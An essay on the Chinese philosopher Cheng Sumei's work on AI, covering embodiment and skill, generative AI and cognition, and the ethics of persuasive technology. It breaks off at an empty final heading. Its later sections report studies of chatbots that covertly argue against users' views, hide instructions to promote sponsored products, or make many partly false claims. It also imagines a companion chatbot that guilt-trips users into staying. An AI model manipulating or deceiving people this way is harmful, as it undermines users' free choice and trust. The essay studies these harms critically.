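# Cheng Sumei on the philosophy and ethics of artificial intelligence

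## Cheng Sumei's position, field and published record

Cheng Sumei (成素梅) is a philosopher of science at the Institute of Philosophy of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences in China, with a background that includes the philosophy of physics. In papers and lectures from 2024 and 2025, she asks how artificial intelligence changes human knowledge, who should answer for technology that influences people, and what happens to work and to the idea of a human being when machines take over tasks that people once considered their own.

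### The Academy and its Institute of Philosophy

The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, founded in 1958, is China's oldest think tank for the humanities and social sciences and the second largest, after the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing. The Shanghai municipal government provides part of its funds, and the rest comes from non-governmental sources in China and abroad. The Academy is closer to a state research institute than to the private policy institutes in Washington or London that the term "think tank" may suggest. Its staff hold academic ranks and publish in university journals, and it has a Communist Party committee with its own propaganda department.

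That department also helps to explain the city's policies to officials and the public. In July 2026 Shanghai's Party committee adopted a document on making the city a leading centre for AI development and governance. The Academy's propaganda department, with the magazine 上海宣传通讯 and the Academy's Institute of Information, then commissioned scholars to write articles interpreting it. One is by Zhang Meixing, an assistant research fellow at the Institute of Information. Zhang (张) (2026), in *人工智能赋能超大城市治理现代化*, describes how AI can help run a city of more than 24 million people. The examples are drones that inspect roads, software that helps arbitrators in Yangpu district analyse cases and draft documents, and sleep monitors, smoke alarms and call buttons for more than 20,000 elderly households in Xuhui district. Zhang wants the city to judge AI by whether it solves people's urgent problems, and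 raises no objection to the policy.

Cheng's papers belong to a more academic side of the Academy's work. In August 2026 Ji Haiqing headed the Institute of Philosophy's research office for the philosophy of science and technology, according to *人工智能与人类命运* (2026), a report from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). Ji appeared at the Shanghai Book Fair with Wang Zhan, who has written a book on AI and the fate of humanity, and raised the question of machines replacing labour. Wang replied that AI should free people from mechanical and repetitive work, and warned against its unrestrained use in sport and leisure, where people find achievement and emotional experience. Cheng writes about the same problem, so she is not alone at the Institute in her interest in AI and work.

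### From the philosophy of physics to AI

Cheng also holds office in the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature. The name comes from *Dialectics of Nature*, a set of unfinished manuscripts in which Friedrich Engels tried to interpret nineteenth-century natural science through materialist philosophy. Editors in Moscow first published them in 1925. In China, "dialectics of nature" became the name of an academic field that has grown far beyond Engels and now covers the philosophy, history and social study of science and technology. The philosophical part of the field is also called "philosophy of science and technology", as in the title of Ji's office.

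AI fits easily into a field this broad. In 2021 the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* ran a special section of three papers on AI and contemporary society. In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, Yuan argued from historical materialism, Marx's view that society rests on how people organise production. Yuan held that AI's benefits and risks both come from its applications, which ultimately depend on the mode of production, so the same technology may serve one society and endanger another. In the second paper, three authors used software to map psychological research on AI in an international citation index from 1998 to 2017, and found six clusters of work. In the third, Wang Lei examined how AI empowers people unevenly and the risks that follow.

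By 2026 the journal's coverage had moved on to questions of method, with a section on the philosophy of AI and on "AI for science", the use of AI in scientific research. In that section, Jiang and Li argue in *Multidimensional Transformation* that AI is pushing philosophy away from metaphysical speculation and towards a practical style of inquiry closer to engineering. They want philosophers to distinguish several types of intelligence and to allow for the complexity and fallibility of the systems they study. Jiang Yi's other research is on Wittgenstein and the history of analytic philosophy. Cheng is therefore one of several established Chinese philosophers who have extended their work to AI without needing to change discipline.

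In *On the Mutual Rebirth of Science-Technology and Philosophy*, Cheng (2025) argues that technology and philosophy need each other. She holds that the technological revolution centred on AI undermines the foundations of traditional philosophy and creates a demand for a new philosophy to suit it. Technology gives philosophers an empirical basis for turning towards practice, and philosophy gives technical innovation a human dimension and a system of values. Cheng hopes that the combination will free people from thinking in opposed pairs and let them redefine what it is to be human.

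Quantum mechanics set a precedent by leading philosophers to rethink causation and measurement. The comparison is an interpretation that Cheng's abstract does not make, but it helps explain why a philosopher of physics might expect a new technology to unsettle old concepts. In the second half of her claim, Cheng writes that technological innovation cannot travel alone through a wilderness without philosophy. This is harder to accept as a description, because engineers have built very capable AI systems with little help from philosophers. It makes better sense as a claim about what innovation ought to include, but that claim needs an argument about which values should guide technology and who should choose them.

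### Posts

The sources for Cheng's posts differ only on whether she is deputy director of the Institute of Philosophy. The journal *Technology and Language* gives her that title on its author page for Cheng (2024), in *Ethical Reflections on Persuasive Technology*. The page is undated. The listing was presumably still online after the paper appeared in the fourth issue of 2024, but the title may be older.

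Two Chinese journals describe her post differently. The author's note in *A Deep Inquest into Human Nature Resulting from the Artificial Intelligent Revolution* (Cheng, January 2024) lists her as a 研究员 at the Institute. This is the top research rank in a Chinese academy, equivalent to a full professorship, though the usual translation, "research fellow", sounds junior in English. The September 2025 paper on science and philosophy lists her as a professor at the Academy.

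The fullest list dates from October 2025, when Cheng gave a lecture on AI and human cognition at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC). UESTC's *Professor Cheng Sumei Addresses the 15th "Humanities × Technology" Thinkers' Forum* (2025) gives three posts:

- a research post at the Academy's Institute of Philosophy;
- the deputy directorship of the philosophy of physics committee in the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature;
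- the vice-presidency of the Shanghai Philosophy Society.

The omission of the deputy directorship from the two journal papers is weak evidence that Cheng had left the post, because Chinese journals often print an author's academic rank and leave out administrative offices. Its omission from the UESTC notice is stronger evidence. The organisers were introducing a guest of honour and gave enough detail to mention a committee of a learned society, so they would probably have mentioned a deputy directorship of the Institute if she still held it. She had most likely given up the office by October 2025, though no dated source records when. The three posts listed in the UESTC notice, now a little over a year old, are the best evidence of her current position.

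### The two funded projects

Cheng's papers credit two major projects of the National Social Science Fund, the Chinese state's main source of competitive grants for the humanities and social sciences. The January 2024 paper credits project 21&ZD063, "Philosophical research on responsible artificial intelligence and its practice" (负责任的人工智能及其实践的哲学研究). The September 2025 paper lists only a project number, 24ZD320, so the credit does not show whether that project is about AI.

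Cheng's funding credits link her work to the two projects, but neither paper names a project leader and her role in the projects is not established. A major project can support many researchers besides its leader, and each of them may print the project number under a paper. In its 2024 call for major projects, the National Office for Philosophy and Social Sciences (全国哲学社会科学工作办公室) invited institutions to bid on 375 topics. It planned, as a rule, to award one project per topic and to pay 600,000 to 800,000 yuan for each. Universities, academies of social sciences, Party schools, ministries and military colleges could all apply. The Office encouraged bids that crossed disciplines, regions and institutions, with one institution taking formal responsibility.

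Project 24ZD320 probably belongs to the 2024 round, since its number begins with 24 and 320 falls within the range of the 375 topics on offer that year. Mu and Ma (2024) reported from Lanzhou University, in *A Major Project of Prof. WANG Xuejun Approved by NSSFC*, that the Office published the list of successful 2024 projects on 12 December. Cheng's paper reached the journal less than five months later, on 26 April 2025. If the project does belong to the 2024 round, the paper is one of its early products, and the review that the Office conducts two years after approval is due around the end of 2026.

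The call also requires applicants to keep to the "correct" political direction. The Office gives priority to research that supports the Party's theoretical work and China's modernisation, and it wants the results to serve the strategic needs of the Party and the state. Because the Office publishes the topics and researchers bid for them, a grant for the philosophy of responsible AI suggests that the state wanted work on that question. The terms do not show that the Office dictated any of Cheng's conclusions. They come from the 2024 round, and those of the 2021 round may have differed in detail.

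Cheng's influence on policy is not established. A funder may want research on a subject without acting on its results. UESTC lists a research position and two offices in learned societies for her, but no government advisory role. The Academy's ties to the city's Party committee could give its researchers a way to reach officials. Zhang's article is evidence of such ties, but it comes from a different institute and is about explaining a policy that the committee had already adopted. An official consultation with Cheng, or a policy document that cites her, would be much better evidence of influence than her funding or employer.

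### The papers on AI

Cheng's work on AI from these two years consists of philosophical argument. The abstracts of the January 2024 and September 2025 papers report no experiments or surveys, so her factual claims, such as that intelligent machines have greatly changed the forms of human work, have to rely on other people's research. Because the abstracts give her conclusions with little of the argument, they are good evidence of what she believes but weaker evidence of why she believes it.

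Both papers have abstracts in Chinese and English that do not always match, and where they differ the Chinese is the safer guide. In the 2025 paper, Cheng describes what technology does to the foundations of philosophy as 反噬, a word for a creature turning to bite its owner. The English abstract has "erosion", which is slower and less personal. It also has "ethical system" for 价值系统 ("value system"), which is broader. In the January 2024 paper, 精神技术化 is translated as "technicalization of human spirit". "Technologization of the mind" is closer to Cheng's meaning, because 精神 covers mental life in general and her examples include the internet and wearable devices. She pairs it with the technologization of the body through techniques such as gene editing and brain-computer interfaces.

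The main items, in order of date, are these:

- **January 2024.** *A Deep Inquest into Human Nature*, on work, the body and the mind, in the humanities and social sciences journal of East China Normal University, pages 9–16. The evidence is the abstract, in Chinese and English.
- **2024, fourth issue.** *Ethical Reflections on Persuasive Technology*, on technology that changes people's attitudes and behaviour, in *Technology and Language*, pages 143–157. This is an open-access journal, so the paper is available in full.
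- **September 2025.** *On the Mutual Rebirth of Science-Technology and Philosophy*, in the social science journal of Northeastern University in China, pages 21–27. The evidence is again the abstract in both languages.
- **14 October 2025.** The lecture at UESTC on generative AI and human cognition. The evidence is the summary by the UESTC organisers, who paraphrase Cheng and give no transcript.

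## Knowledge, the body and generative AI

More than ten years before the lecture at UESTC, Cheng was writing about what machines can know. She started from the work of Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and long-standing critic of AI. In 2013 she and Yao Yanqin published an interview with Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, and a paper on the brothers' model of how people acquire skills. In 2017 she and Zhao Fengfang wrote about "skilful coping", Dreyfus's term for how experts respond to a situation without stopping to reason about it.

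Zhang Shuai and Wang Nan (2021) cite all three pieces in *Dreyfus' Model of Skill Acquisition from the Perspective of Phenomenology*. They cite the 2013 paper for the point that a learner goes through emotional, practical and cognitive changes. That single line is little evidence of Cheng's own view, so the argument set out here is Dreyfus's, and it is unclear how much of it Cheng accepts.

### From rules to intuition

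Philosophers commonly distinguish knowing a fact from knowing how to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives examples such as knowing that Ithaca is in New York State and knowing how to play the piano. Skilled knowledge is knowing how to do something, which people learn through practice and cannot fully write down as rules. Dreyfus put it at the centre of human thought. White explains in *Hubert Dreyfus* that he treated skilful coping, rather than deliberation, as the model case of human intelligence. His position is a form of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body and acting in a world, and is more than processing symbols.

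The brothers proposed their model in 1980, when engineers were building expert systems. These were programs that applied the rules human specialists gave when someone asked how they solved problems. By 2009 the model had six stages:

1. Novices follow rules about features that anyone can recognise. A learner driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches 10.
2. Advanced beginners also use cues that make sense only with some experience, such as the sound of the engine.
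3. Competent learners notice more cues than they can handle, so they choose a plan without being sure that it is right, and feel responsible for the result.
4. Proficient performers see at once what matters in a situation but still have to work out what to do.
5. Experts see what matters and what to do about it, and act without rules.
6. Masters keep looking for better ways to act, even if their performance drops for a while, and develop a style of their own.

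The turning point is the third stage. Real situations differ in small ways, and the learner cannot yet tell which differences matter. More rules would not help, because the learner would still have to judge which ones mattered. Dreyfus thought people get past this stage through involvement. They take a risk, feel pleased or sorry about the outcome, and gradually come to respond well without working out why.

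Dreyfus's evidence included a study of Air Force flight instructors, who taught trainees a rule for scanning the instruments. When psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes in a flight simulator, they found that the instructors did not follow the rule themselves. He concluded that experts follow no rules at all, but the study does not establish this, since the instructors may have followed another rule that they could not state. It does show that experts can be wrong about how they work, which was a serious problem for anyone building a program from their descriptions.

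Dreyfus held that only a learner who is emotionally involved and physically present can go beyond competence, the third stage. An expert system has rules but no body, so it can reach competence at most. He set the same limit for students who learn only at a distance. Those students have bodies, so his requirement was that the body be engaged in the activity itself.

### Objections to the model

Zhang and Wang find the model uneven. If learners gradually replace rules with intuition, intuition should grow a little at each stage, but it appears abruptly at the fourth stage, and the rules vanish at the fifth. They suspect that Dreyfus conflated the way machines learn, which has to start from rules that people give them, with the way human beginners learn, which often does not. Cheng Rui and Fu Qiqin (2024), in *The Rupture and Reconciliation of the Model of Skill Acquisition*, also see a break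 and attribute it to Dreyfus's assumption that AI has to resemble a human being. Their paper appeared in 哲学分析 (*Philosophical Analysis*), which Cheng Sumei now edits.

In 2015 the same journal published an exchange between Dreyfus and the philosopher John Searle, listing Cheng alongside them, presumably as translator. Searle objected that tennis players have to know the score and want to win, so their skill involves beliefs and desires. Dreyfus replied that a player under pressure should relax and simply respond to the situation. Evidence from working experts favours Searle. *What is Skilled Coping?*, an interview study of a professional string quartet, concludes that skilled playing covers a range of connected mental states, some of them highly reflective.

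None of this restores the expert system, because experts may think while they work and still be unable to write down all they know. But generative AI does not need experts to write rules. A large language model picks up patterns from an enormous number of examples, including patterns that nobody has put into words. Guo and Zhu (2024), in *Research on the Foundation of Dreyfus' Criticism Against Artificial Intelligence*, hold that Dreyfus's critique remains relevant after neural networks. That can be true only of his argument about the body, because the difficulty of writing down what experts know no longer limits AI.

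### Mathematics without a body

In October 2026, AI systems without bodies solved major open problems in theoretical computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast algorithm to do it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

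A follower of Dreyfus might answer that mathematics was always the easy case for computers. According to Guo (2026), in *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition*, Dreyfus accepted that computers could handle whatever people can define and encode explicitly. That includes checking a proof but not finding one, because no rule tells a mathematician which construction to try. Dreyfus also applied his model to theoretical science, where, as Zhang and Wang report, he thought an apprentice still has to imitate a teacher to pick up abilities that no rule describes. A new construction for a problem that specialists had failed to solve is expert work by any ordinary measure, so a system without a body has gone well past the third stage.

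This refutes the strong claim that nothing without a body can perform at an expert level, but not the weaker claim that human intelligence depends on the body, because the way a language model finds a proof reveals little about how people find one. Guo separates the two claims on other grounds, arguing that Dreyfus made a good case that human intelligence is embodied but tended to slide into saying that all intelligence must be embodied in the human way. Although a machine does not need a body to perform at an expert level, having one can help. Guo cites work from Fei-Fei Li's team at Stanford, which found that, with computing power held equal, the physical structure of an artificial agent's body was related to how well it solved problems.

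The best reply in defence of embodiment is that the models learned from people who had bodies. Guo points to linguistic research that traces basic concepts such as up and down, or containment, to how human bodies are built and move. Mathematicians constantly use such concepts in their papers, so on this view the body contributes to the model indirectly, through text. The reply has the merit of yielding a prediction, that models should do worse at skills people rarely describe in writing, such as much manual work. But it also weakens the case for embodiment, since it no longer requires each thinker to have a body, only that somebody had one earlier.

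That concession brings the embodied view close to its main rival in Guo's paper. The sociologist Harry Collins holds that taking part in a community's language matters far more than having a particular kind of body. He found that colour-blind people could talk about colour as well as people with normal sight, and he passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in conversation with physicists in the field, though he had never done their work. Guo objects that all these people had grown up with bodies before they learned the new vocabulary. That was a fair objection to the evidence at the time, but language models never grew up with bodies, and they now do much more than hold a conversation.

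The proofs are also difficult for Collins's account to explain. He thought that machines look intelligent largely because their users fill in the gaps, and he estimated that users did 90% of the mental work in conversations with ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. But OpenAI also released a version of its proof of the conjecture for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step and does not fill in gaps. Collins is right that mathematics is a social practice, since people still supplied the problem, the definitions and the mathematical tradition that makes the answer interesting, but the users did not supply the proof.

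Dreyfus's limit was about what machines could do. The models may prove theorems without understanding them, but that is a separate claim about inner experience, and no performance could count against it.

### The lecture of October 2025

Cheng's recent claims do not need the strong version of embodiment and fit badly with it. UESTC reports that Cheng listed weaker expert authority among ten challenges that generative AI poses to human cognition, but a machine stuck at the level of a competent beginner would hardly threaten that authority. The organisers name three other challenges: a transfer of cognitive power, algorithmic consensus as a new mechanism of truth, and a wider intelligence gap.

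By their account, Cheng said that generative AI has produced an "artificial cognitive approach" and a "human-machine hybrid cognitive subject". They define neither term. The "approach" probably means a new way of gaining knowledge, from a machine's output instead of a person's own observation or reasoning. The hybrid subject is a knower made up of a person and an AI system working together.

Cheng placed these changes at the end of a long history in which language, writing, printing, the internet and now AI have each transformed human cognition. The list is very broad, and language is an odd inclusion because people did not invent it the way they invented printing. But generative AI does differ from printing and the internet in that it composes text itself rather than spreading what people have written.

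A later paper, *Cognitive Colonization by Generative Search Engines* (Cheng and Baiheitiya, 2026), is more specific about this step. It contrasts traditional search engines, which give people a list of sources to filter themselves, with generative ones, which give them a finished answer. According to the abstract, users of generative search engines may unknowingly follow tracks laid by algorithms, and this "outsourcing" of cognition is very likely to alienate people from their own thinking. The paper's keywords include 平庸之恶, the usual Chinese rendering of "banality of evil", Hannah Arendt's phrase for the harm done by people who do not think about what they are doing. This suggests that Cheng and Baiheitiya fear a moral loss as well as an intellectual one.

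Dreyfus's model could explain why experts might lose authority, though UESTC's account of the lecture does not mention him. If experts judge partly by intuition, they cannot always fully explain what they say, whereas a language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost anything. Someone who judges advice by how well it is explained may prefer the language model, even where the expert is more reliable.

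The discussion afterwards turned to humanoid robots and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that acts through a physical body. Zhang and Wang had suggested in 2021 that sensors and other hardware might give machines a kind of body and so let them reach the higher stages of skill. UESTC lists the topic but does not record whether Cheng agrees.

### Who knows the diagnosis?

An invented case helps test the idea of a hybrid knower. A patient has felt tired and dizzy for months. An AI model suggests Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, based on blood results that show low sodium and high potassium. The doctor had not considered it. She looks again at the patient's hands, sees dark creases in the palms, and orders a hormone test, which confirms the diagnosis.

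Once the test result is back, the doctor knows the diagnosis in the ordinary sense, because the doctor believes it, it is true, and the evidence is good. Just before the test, this was less clear. The model had the blood results but could not see the patient's hands, which the doctor had seen without recognising what they meant. Cheng's term fits this stage best, when the two together had better grounds than either had alone.

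The doctor can also justify the diagnosis by pointing to the palms, the blood results and the test. The model can generate reasons too, but they may not be what produced its answer. If the model had relied on a pattern that nobody could restate, the doctor could have cited only the model's record of being right. Patients trust experienced doctors on much the same basis.

A doctor and an AI system can both produce a false diagnosis, but only the doctor has to answer to the patient for it. Elsewhere, Cheng treats responsibility for forming and spreading beliefs as an ethical matter.

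Liu and Miao (2026), in *On the Cognitive Status of Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Hybrid Cognitive Systems*, would give the doctor the final say over what counts as knowledge here. They start from the theory of extended cognition, which holds that a person's thinking can extend into outside objects, such as a notebook they rely on in place of memory. Liu and Miao accept that AI can be a working part of such a system, but argue that it has no authority of its own. Its place in the system depends on how much agency people hand over to it and whether they accept its output as part of their thinking.

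This fits the doctor who went back to look at the patient's hands. It fits less well with a hurried doctor who approves every suggestion without reading it. That doctor keeps formal authority while the model in effect makes the diagnosis, which is the transfer of cognitive power that worries Cheng. Her worry therefore still applies even if Liu and Miao are right about where authority lies. The hybrid subject works better as a description of how a person and a machine produce knowledge than as the name of a third knower alongside them.

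### Consensus and unequal users

The claim about algorithmic consensus is the most original of the four and the hardest to assess. It seems to mean that people will come to accept a statement as true because AI systems agree on it. Agreement is good evidence only when the sources are independent, and models trained on much the same text can share a mistake, just as ten newspapers can print the same faulty agency report. Cheng and Baiheitiya add that generative search makes sources more alike and spreads false information, partly through "poisoned" training data and partly because models invent facts. Mathematics avoids the problem because a proof checker's result does not depend on how many systems agree, but few of the questions people ask a search engine can be checked that way.

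Experiments are needed to find out whether people do treat agreement between AI systems as proof. A good one would vary how many systems give the same wrong answer, and measure how strongly people believe it and whether they stop consulting other sources.

The evidence on the intelligence gap is better. Wang, Tang and Yu (2025) asked graduate students to write an essay with the help of generative AI, and divided them by their marks. The high scorers already knew significantly more about the subject. They quickly understood and planned the task for themselves, gave the system precise requests, and selected from its answers and reworked them. The low scorers tended to use simpler kinds of thinking and made fewer connections between them.

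This fits Cheng's concern that AI will help most those who already know most. The study does not show that AI widened the gap, since all the students used it, and those who know more about a subject tend to write better essays anyway. The results also complicate the warning about outsourcing, because the high scorers gave part of the task to AI and still thought hard about it. But Wang and colleagues studied a single writing activity, so they could not have detected a gradual loss of ability over years of use.

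## Persuasive technology and who answers for it

People who hand part of their thinking to a machine give whoever runs it a chance to influence them. Cheng wrote about that influence before the UESTC lecture, in two papers on persuasive technology. The first, *An Ethical Examination of Persuasive Technology* (Cheng, 2023), is in Chinese and credits the state-funded project on responsible AI. The second is Cheng's 2024 English paper. Their abstracts make nearly the same argument but differ on who should take responsibility.

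### What counts as persuasive

Cheng defines persuasive technology as interactive computer technology that can influence or change people's perceptions, attitudes or behaviour. A fitness app that praises a daily walk would qualify, as would a booking site that warns that only two rooms are left.

Cheng defines persuasive technology by what it can do. When computer scientists first wrote about the ethics of persuasive software in the 1990s, they meant products that somebody had built in order to persuade. Cheng's definition also covers a chatbot built to answer questions, if its answers can shift what people believe. This wider definition suits language models, which can change opinions whether or not anyone planned it. But it is hard to reconcile with Cheng's main complaint, that the persuasive intent behind these products is hidden, because it includes products that nobody intended to be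 persuasive.

### Novelty, concealment and polymorphism

Cheng considers the technology dangerous because it is new, works out of sight and takes many forms. Together, these features hide the intent to persuade, limit the user's free choice and put the user at a disadvantage. The abstracts do not match each feature to a harm, but the connections are fairly easy to infer.

Most adults know what a car salesman wants and are sceptical of what he says. They lack that experience with a new kind of product, so novelty can hide a motive that would be obvious in a showroom. Concealment narrows choice more directly, since people cannot turn down an offer they do not recognise as one. Polymorphism means that one system can act as a tutor and later as a shop assistant, and can word its advice differently for each person. A user who has learned to resist one form may not recognise the next. Users also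 cannot easily warn each other, because each has seen something slightly different. Polymorphism fits generative AI much better than it fits earlier apps and websites.

In the 2023 paper, Cheng adds that such products turn addiction into a new "opium" (鸦片). In China the word recalls the nineteenth-century wars that Britain fought to protect its opium trade, and in 2021 a state newspaper had called online games "spiritual opium". The comparison suggests that the seller profits from a habit that harms the buyer, and that the problem is too large to leave to individual willpower. The English paper omits the word and says only that the products might be addictive. This milder claim is easier to defend because a company can redesign an app, whereas opium is addictive because of its chemistry.

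### Why blame is hard to assign

People usually blame someone who could have foreseen and prevented a harm. Cheng argues that data-driven systems undermine both conditions. Their behaviour is partly random and uncertain, so their makers may not have foreseen the harm. Many agents also contribute to the result, so each can blame another.

The Chinese abstract uses 多重能动者 ("multiple agents") where both English abstracts use "moral agents". An artificial agent (a machine or program that acts with some autonomy) could be one of the "multiple agents" without being open to blame. If it were a moral agent, the company behind it could try to shift blame onto the software, which is harder to do under the Chinese wording.

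Chen and Li (2019), in *Mediation Theory Analysis and Ethical Problems Study of Persuasive Technology*, had already tried to explain why persuasion by machine has uncertain results. They used mediation theory, which holds that technologies shape how people perceive the world and act in it. Their ethics starts from respect for the wishes of the person being persuaded. Cheng puts more weight on the people who make and run the technology.

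The unpredictability is easy to exaggerate. Engineers cannot predict exactly which sentence a chatbot will produce, but they can predict that training it to keep people talking will have that effect. A company that chose that training target did foresee the kind of harm, even if it did not foresee the particular case.

### Active responsibility

Cheng proposes an ethical review of the whole process, from research and development to use. Cheng also wants to end the division between theoretical ethics, which studies what concepts such as responsibility mean, and applied ethics, which uses them to judge particular cases. Under that division, an applied ethicist who found that nobody foresaw a harm would apply the usual idea of responsibility and conclude that nobody was to blame. Cheng would instead widen both the meaning of "responsibility" and the ways people use the word. An engineer who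 says "I am responsible" after an accident is admitting fault, while one who says it before a launch is accepting a duty. The second use is close to what Cheng calls active responsibility, which means taking on responsibility for a technology in advance instead of waiting to be held to account after harm.

The two papers do not clearly agree on who should actively take responsibility. The Chinese abstract describes the ethics of technology as moving from passively bearing responsibility to actively taking it on, and names no group. The English abstract describes a shift away from responsibility for "passively conceived users" and towards "their actively taking responsibility", which seems to leave this to the users. This may be a mistake in the English. If Cheng does mean users, the proposal is weaker, because the same abstract says they are at a disadvantage and may not know that anyone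 is trying to influence them.

An imaginary companion chatbot illustrates how the remedies might work. A small company licenses a language model from a larger one, gives it the personality of a patient friend, and trains it further to lengthen conversations. One user talks to it for 50 minutes every evening. Whenever the user says goodnight, it replies that it will be lonely. Nobody wrote that line; it emerged because the training favoured replies that delayed goodbyes.

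Reviewers who examined only the finished chatbot might test it for insults and dangerous advice, and pass it. To review the whole process, they would begin earlier, by asking whether longer conversations were an acceptable target. Testers would then say goodbye to the chatbot a few thousand times and read its replies. After release, the company would watch for users who were spending longer with it in the evenings. Active responsibility would mean doing all this before a parent or journalist complained.

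It is unclear, though, who that somebody is. The small company chose the target, the larger one built a model that could play a lonely friend, and the user picked the personality. Cheng's abstracts do not cover how to divide the work among the three or who may stop a launch. If everyone has a general duty to be active, each may reasonably expect another to act first, and the problem of many agents comes back.

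Luo and Li make a similar proposal in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Based on Moral Regulation Mechanisms*. They would design ethical values into the system, respond at every stage, and share governance among many parties. Shared governance has the same weakness unless someone decides who does what.

Under a set of design principles from 1999, the creators of persuasive software are answerable for its effects, but only for those they could reasonably predict. They must also never try to persuade people of anything they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves. These rules are clearer than Cheng's about who must act, but the limit to predictable effects would give the makers of a learning system an easy defence. Cheng's approach removes that defence by making it part of the job to find out what the system does.

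The philosopher Andreas Spahn instead used discourse ethics, a theory associated with Jürgen Habermas that derives moral rules from the conditions of honest communication. Spahn placed persuasion between manipulation and convincing, and asked whether a technology treats its user as a partner in a conversation or as a target. The lonely chatbot fails that test because it gives the user no reason to stay that they could weigh. Spahn's approach helps explain what is wrong with the chatbot's reply, a point Cheng's abstracts leave fairly vague, but it is less useful for identifying the person who should have prevented it.

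### Is hidden persuasion more powerful?

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that open persuasion worked much better than hidden persuasion, although Cheng's emphasis on concealment might suggest the opposite. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third also used an unmodified chatbot but finished with one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

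The groups also differed in how much argument they met, so the experiment does not show that concealment weakens persuasion. The open conversation was entirely about economic policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, and many people may seldom discuss it with a chatbot. The result is still reassuring about secret political campaigns that depend on users raising the topic. It is less so about companion chatbots, because what a company most wants to influence is whether the user stays, and that comes up every evening.

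An experiment on shopping separates the two factors better. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 readers choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, the figure fell to 40.7%, and readers' accuracy in identifying the promoted books fell from 17.9% to 9.5%. Cheng's objection to concealment is therefore stronger as a point about consent than about persuasive power, since hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but people cannot object to influence they have not noticed.

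*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides the best evidence for Cheng's focus on intent. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. People who were told nothing extra moved 12.6 points towards its position on a 100-point scale. Those who saw a prominent label saying that the content came from AI moved 13.1 points, which was no real difference, and nearly everyone had recognised the chatbot as AI anyway. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, and moved only 6.3 points. All the participants knew that a campaign was behind the conversation, so the details of the method seem to have mattered.

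This finding also exposes a weakness in the 1999 principles, under which creators should disclose their motives and methods unless this would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. If disclosure halves the effect, anyone campaigning for a cause they believe in could claim the exception.

Disclosure does not always work, however. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned Americans that a chatbot was biased against their party, which cut the chatbot's effect by 28%. In the e-book experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the share choosing a sponsored book only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered people two index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 points, and it was just as effective when people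 knew it came from a bank with an interest in the sale. Perhaps people guard their political opinions more closely than their choice of a book or a fund. Either way, a notice on the screen is not enough, which supports Cheng's case for reviewing the product itself.

AI can also persuade without any obvious trick. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI models against elite debaters, four of them world champions, in text conversations about British policy. Although the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, the AI models moved opinion by 4.6 points more. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI.

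The participants were poor judges of those claims, and whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no connection with the share of claims that were false. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Most people cannot inspect 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, so they are at a disadvantage even when every argument is visible. Cheng's third harm therefore does not depend on concealment and deserves at least as much attention.

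The effects of a single conversation mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world. One-off campaigns may well achieve less than their sponsors hope, but a companion that talks to someone every day does not depend on the effect of any one conversation lasting.

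### The evidence on addiction

The evidence for the "opium" comparison is thinner. In *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, an article for the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, Zhong (钟) (2026) reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese school pupils. Over 60% had used AI, and nearly half turned to it when they were troubled. Sun Hongyan, who led the survey, thinks AI appeals to adolescents because it answers at once and never rejects them. Zhong also describes a boy who chatted until late at night, lost interest in playing outside and became irritable.

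The survey shows that many children confide in AI, which is different from addiction. A child who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may be doing something sensible. Addiction would mean that children kept using it despite harm, or tried to stop and could not. The boy's story is closer to addiction, but it is one mother's account, and children who are already unhappy may turn to chatbots. To test Cheng's claim, researchers would need to follow children over time and compare products designed to prolong conversations with products that are not. Dependence on AI companions is a reasonable worry, but "opium" overstates the evidence so far.

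### China's rules on human-like AI

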